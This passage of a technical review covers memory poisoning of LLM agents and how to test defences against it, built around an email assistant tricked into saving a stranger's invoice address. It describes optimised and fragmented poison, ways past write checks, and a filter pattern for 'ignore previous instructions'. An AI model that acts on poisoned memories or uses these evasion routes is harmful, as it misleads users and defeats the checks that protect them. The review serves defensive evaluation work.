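| Recall | A later task brought that meaning back | 76.1% of all cases |
| Adoption | The agent's plan or tool calls followed it | 53.7% of all cases |
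| Outside consequence | Another system recorded the harmful result | 50.3% of all cases, counting the full chain |
| Repair | The harmful meaning was gone from the store | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Preservation | Every required good memory was still there | 62.5% of poisoned cases |

The storage rate probably overstates the risk from an ordinary email. In the benchmark's published example, the task itself includes an instruction for the agent to save the harmful exception.

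For the repair, agents received a request to check their memory against trusted files and correct anything unsafe. The request did not identify the bad record. Agents removed the harmful meaning and kept every required good memory in only 56.1% of poisoned cases. In another 30.2%, they removed the harmful meaning but lost at least one good memory.

The share of poisoned cases with a complete repair varied widely:

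| Agent and memory | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, own files | 46% | 70% | 88% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% |
| OpenClaw, linked Mem0 | 39% | 56% | 87% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Hermes, own files | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Hermes, linked Mem0 | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 21% | 49% | 24% |

A-MEM gave the best results with OpenClaw, but with Hermes it gave the worst results for two of the three models, so a designer can't choose a memory system without considering the agent it will run with. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause of this difference. They ran each case once per combination, and the judge model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

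Repair may be harder in real use, because the benchmark tested it on a copy of the store from just after the poisoning, before the agent had acted on the harmful content. An assistant that has used the stranger's address for three weeks will have more contaminated records to find.

### Comparing the store before and after

Chen and colleagues judged repairs by comparing snapshots of the store, and did not accept the agent's own report or a record of its delete calls as proof. A successful delete call may remove only one of several copies, and the harmful meaning may be split across records. An agent can also honestly report that it deleted a record without knowing that a summary repeats it. A write accepted by the memory tool is not proof either, because in about 7% of cases the store did not contain the harmful meaning afterward.

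The comparison also has to cover meaning. Rewriting "User wants invoices sent to the new address" as "A stranger claimed this, and the user rejected it" is a valid repair, although the address is still there. Deleting one copy of a good record does no damage if another remains. Emptying the store removes the harmful meaning but fails the preservation checkpoint.

After repairing the store, the software should load it in a new session, replace the real sending tool with a harmless copy, and repeat the request that went wrong. A clean snapshot doesn't prove that the agent's behavior has changed, because the snapshot excludes caches that the evaluator cannot read, and a good record that survives may no longer come up in searches.

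This test needs several questions. Yao and colleagues told agents to forget a piece of information, and in one set of tasks none of them revealed it at the next ordinary request. But when the researchers tried six different prompts on each agent, including one asking what it had been told to forget, every agent revealed the information at least once. For the email assistant, the tests should include sending an invoice, asking for the accountant's address and using a few unrelated memories that should have survived. Running the same tests on a copy that never read the stranger's email helps, because even a clean agent sometimes makes the suspicious choice, as the 32% in the provider test shows.

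### What no repair can undo

Su and colleagues exclude outside effects from what their rollback can reverse, and Wang and colleagues note that such effects need a separate action to compensate for them. For the email assistant, the position is roughly this:

| What the agent did | Can the software undo it? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Saved a record, summary or skill | Yes, with snapshots or complete links | Test the agent afterwards |
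| Edited a file | Yes, if an old version exists | Check whether anyone used the bad version |
| Created a forwarding rule | The rule, but not the emails already forwarded | Find out what was sent |
| Sent an invoice to a stranger | No | Warn the people affected |
| Disclosed a password | No | Change the password |

Rerunning old steps can repeat the damage. If the repair replays the step in which the assistant sent an invoice, it might send another one. Yao and colleagues avoid this by simulating actions with outside effects during the replay and using each call's identifier to prevent duplicates.

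An assistant needs a check before it sends messages, makes payments or discloses information, however good its repair system is. Checks on ordinary memory writes can be less strict if the software can trace and reverse those writes, because a false preference that the assistant has never used is easy to remove. But this is safe only while an independent check on actions, which does not treat memory as proof of permission, prevents the assistant from acting on the preference.

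Skills deserve a stricter check before the agent saves them, even though a skill is only a file. Shang and colleagues tested each new skill on separate tasks, reviewed it for false or contradictory advice, and kept it only if it improved results when used with the other skills. Their agent improved in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills, compared with 62% without the separate test of each skill. For the email assistant, this would mean testing an invoice skill on a few past invoices with known correct recipients before using it on a new one.

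## Testing a placement and measuring its cost

Published results can narrow the choice of checks, but they come from other models, memory systems and tasks. A-MemGuard, for example, raised no false alarms in one study and blocked eight of ten good records in another. Suppose the designer of the email assistant is choosing between a write check and an action check to stop the stranger's claim about invoices. A fair test could run like this:

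1. Fix everything except the checks, including the model version, memory system, prompts, tasks and scoring method.
2. Run the assistant with no check, with each check alone and with both. If there are more than two checks, also run the full set with one removed at a time, to find out whether the others catch the same attacks.
3. Plant the attack in one session, then run perhaps 20 more, each with a fresh context.
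4. Record separately whether the false claim entered memory, whether memory returned it and whether the assistant acted on it.
5. Let the attacker rewrite the email for each arrangement of checks.
6. Run every arrangement on ordinary email too, and count false alarms, failed tasks, delay and tokens.
7. Repeat each run, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

For step 5, a designer can copy the search that Yang and colleagues used to optimize their poison. The search keeps the text that causes harm in the largest number of later tasks, provided the agent still does its ordinary work well enough. A real attacker would probably also want the agent to keep working, since a user is likely to investigate if it stops.

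### Finding out where an attack stopped

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the check. Gao and colleagues therefore sorted their results under write-time defences into four outcomes: the defence blocked the poisoned record, the agent saved it but did not retrieve it, the agent retrieved it without harm, or the retrieved record caused the harmful answer. To identify the last outcome, they removed the poison from the retrieved memories and repeated the request. This turned 89% to 96% of the harmful answers into clean ones, depending on the type of attack.

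When the attacker split the poison into harmless-looking fragments, the attack failed in 39% of cases because memory didn't return all the fragments together. A designer who counted only the final harm might think the write check had stopped these attacks, and not expect them to succeed once the search function improved.

Usefulness should also be measured in more than one way. Yang and colleagues record whether the agent completes its tasks. In runs that begin with old conversations, they also ask the agent a question about those conversations at the end. A check that discards too many memories could lower the agent's score on that question without affecting how many tasks it completes.

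### What four checks cost without an attack

In *The Price of Safety* (September 2026), Bhowmik measured only the cost of memory checks on ordinary conversations. Bhowmik ran each arrangement three times, using the first 150 messages of five long conversations and 255 questions about them. The agent, memory extraction and model-based checks all used gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and the memory system was Mem0.

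| Check | What it blocked | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write check for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | Nothing | 0% | +0.7 |
| Write check on the source of each message | Nothing | 0% | +0.8 |
| Write check by a language model | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Read check by a language model | 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% | +0.6 |
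| All four | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% | +4.7 |

Because the agent retrieved ten memories per question, the 2.2% rate meant that the read check withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. It dropped each wrongly rejected memory 2.4 times on average.

An outside annotator then reviewed 50 of the dropped memories without knowing how the agent had answered. Only two drops were justified by the memory's content, and in both the annotator was unsure and Bhowmik decided. Twenty-six of the other 48 drops removed a memory relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

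Accuracy therefore did not reflect most of the read check's mistakes. These mistakes could matter more for the email assistant, which might send an invoice to an old address if a memory is missing.

### Why the accuracy results are uncertain

No check caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the test could have missed a small one. Only 200 of the 255 questions measured ordinary accuracy. The other 55 asked about things the conversations did not support, so the agent was supposed to decline to answer. With the read check on, four of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The measured change in accuracy depends on those ten answers, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

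Running each arrangement three times reduces the effect of randomness in the model, but it doesn't add new questions. The confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so going from about ±3.2 points to ±1 would take about ten times as many questions.

Five conversations are also too few for a test that treats each conversation as one observation. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible patterns of gains and losses, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Even if accuracy fell in all five conversations, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold.

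The apparent gain of 4.7 points is not good evidence of a benefit either. The model-based write check blocked one message in each of three conversations, which changed the memories that Mem0 extracted from later messages. The comparison was therefore between different memory stores, and accuracy can vary between stores by chance. The source check blocked nothing, yet accuracy in one conversation was 9.1 points higher (three of 33 questions) with it on.

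### Separating a check's position from its method

The read check blocked items more than five times as often as the model-based write check, but its position may not be the reason. The two checks used different prompts, and the write check judged each whole message once, with the speaker's name. The read check judged a short extracted memory every time the agent retrieved it, without the original message or the user's question.

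A designer could separate these explanations by using the same model and prompt in both positions, then running the read check with and without the original message. If the message reduced false alarms, the designer could leave the read check where it is and store the original message with each memory. Bhowmik suggests giving the read check this information but did not test it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, did put the same safety model in two positions. Their agent controlled a simulated household robot, and the attacker was the user. The safety model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, checked either the user's request before planning or the finished plan before the robot moved. These are the results for its text-only version:

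| Measure | Check on the request | Check on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, average of five methods | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| Missed when the attacker used harmless wording | 67.2% | 48.5% |
| Missed when another model repeatedly refined the attack | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Safe requests wrongly blocked | 2.7% | 21.7% |

On average, checking the request and checking the plan missed similar shares of attacks. When a request's innocent wording hid the harm, the harm was easier to detect in the plan, but checking the plan produced eight times as many false alarms. Because the two checks missed different attacks, a designer should compare them separately for each kind of attack.

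### A change of model that looked like the cost of a check

An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* reported that the read check lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. But the agent without the check had answered with gemini-3.1-flash-lite, while the agent with it had used gpt-4o-mini, which also produced the check's verdicts. No call failed, and the numbers looked plausible.

To find the cause of the reported drop in accuracy, Bhowmik ran gpt-4o-mini with no check. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the drop. Both that difference and the remaining 1.5 points could have been due to chance. When everything ran on the original model, the drop disappeared.

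Other differences between runs are harder to notice. Mem0 puts the current date into the prompt that extracts memories, and memory stores built from the same conversation on different days agreed on at most 47 of 150 messages. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a failed call to the checking model as approval, so a check could stop working without any visible error. A designer should use the same date in every run, log which model handles each call, and stop the run if a check fails to return a verdict. The designer should also do the runs close together in time, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

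### Counting false alarms

A test with no false alarms only sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports none in 110 harmless tool results for its entry check, with an upper limit of 2.7%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmless items. At that rate, an assistant that reads 100 emails a day could still wrongly block two or three of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless emails without a false alarm.

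The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless text is used in the test. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested detectors on ordinary instructions and on harmless sentences containing words common in injections. ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.9% of the ordinary instructions and 42.8% of the sentences containing those words. The email assistant's test set should therefore include the company's own phishing warnings and real suppliers' messages about new bank details.

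False alarm rates for action checks vary widely. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that explains the problem and lets the agent try again. The check wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks the agent had previously passed and turned 30 of its 151 previous failures into passes. These results call for some caution because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, powered the check, generated the tasks and judged the results. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

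In Wang and colleagues' tests, a check called RoboSafe gave the best protection, missing only 7% of attacks, but it was too restrictive to be practical. It blocked 91% of safe requests, and the robot completed only 11% of its tasks, compared with 65% without a check.

### Measuring delay and tokens

Delay depends heavily on the kind of check. *AgentRedBench*'s small classifier adds about 0.04 seconds per tool result on an ordinary processor. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a language model on every tool call and takes 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time on *AgentDojo* tasks. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) takes 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent itself. It also explains its decision and can write a question for the user. Over 50 tool calls, *StepGuard* would add about 30 seconds and *SAFETY SENTRY* about 79 seconds.

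Token counts don't reliably predict how long a defence takes. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a defence that used less than half as many tokens as Progent on *AgentDojo* but took about three times as long per task. The same defence used 1.45 times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. The designer needs to measure both tokens and time, because tokens determine much of the bill and slow checks keep the user waiting.

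False alarms can also make a check look faster than it is, because a blocked task ends early. One check in Wang and colleagues' study appeared to reduce the average time per task by 4%. Timing the check separately avoids this problem.

### Whether six checks work better than one

*S³* (August 2026) combines six existing defences, each assigned to a stage of the agent's work. When the agent reaches a stage, a separate guard agent runs the relevant check and tries to repair any problem so that the task can continue. In their household tasks, Xiao and colleagues introduced a hazard at one stage at a time. The table shows how often the agent finished the harmless part of its task and avoided the hazard:

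| Where the hazard entered | Check assigned to that stage | With that check alone | With all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Filter on the request | 60.7% | 100% |
| Retrieved memory | A-MemGuard | 100% | 100% |
| Plan | Rules on the plan | 97.0% | 100% |
| Choice of tool call | Rules on the tool call | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Tool execution | Inspection and repair afterwards | 100% | 100% |
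| Tool result | Extraction of only the expected data | 100% | 100% |

If the designer knows where the hazard will enter, the check for that stage is usually enough. The other checks help when the hazard enters somewhere else. For example, A-MemGuard alone stopped none of the hazards that entered through the user's request.

Much of the checks' benefit comes from letting the agent finish its task. The inspection and repair check alone kept hazards to 2.2% or less at all six stages, but when the hazard entered through the choice of tool call, the agent safely completed only 4.4% of its tasks. With all six checks running, removing repair reduced safe completion to between 0% and 15%, depending on the stage.

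Xiao and colleagues did not remove one check at a time from the full set, so a smaller combination might work just as well. They also included a hazard in every test of the full system, so the system's false alarm rate on ordinary work is unknown.

The full system called the guard agent 10 to 16 times per task. Without a lightweight filter that skips unnecessary checks, it made 25 to 37 calls. Xiao and colleagues do not report delays, but at *SAFETY SENTRY*'s speed, 10 to 16 calls would take about 16 to 25 seconds.

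Stacking added less overhead in Bhowmik's test, where the extra tokens equaled the sum of what each check added separately and accuracy was the same as with the model-based write check alone. However, the write checks blocked only three messages per repeat, so they had little chance to interfere with the read check.

### Signs of a bad test

Several faults can make a check look better than it is:

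- The test ends after one session. Dash and colleagues point out that earlier injection benchmarks measure an attack only in the session where it arrives, so they miss harm that returns through memory.
- Every attack is recognizable when the agent saves it. Karunanidhi's write check detected 83% of indirect injections but refused none of 360 plain false statements. Those statements made up 1.2% of the memory store and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.
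- The test reports one average usefulness score. In the Trojan Hippo tests, this average stayed fairly high even when one type of task stopped working completely.
- The check never fires. Bhowmik's source check could not have blocked anything, because the conversations did not record where messages came from. Its zero token cost is real, but the test gives no information about its false alarms.

A check can also detect an attack for the wrong reason. Before Karunanidhi added a language model, the write check detected 155 of 250 indirect injections. A filter for passwords and other private data caught all 155, because the attacks happened to contain text that looked like private data. The rules meant to detect injections caught none, so an attacker who left out such text would have got past the check.

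Test data can also make a source label look more useful than it is. Karunanidhi tested a read check that ranked memories from untrusted sources lower. When every untrusted memory in the test was false, the check raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false statements and marked the genuine memories needed for the answers as untrusted. The same check reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%, because it pushed out every memory the agent needed. Much of what an email assistant needs to remember comes from other people's emails, so its test data should include many true, useful records from untrusted senders.
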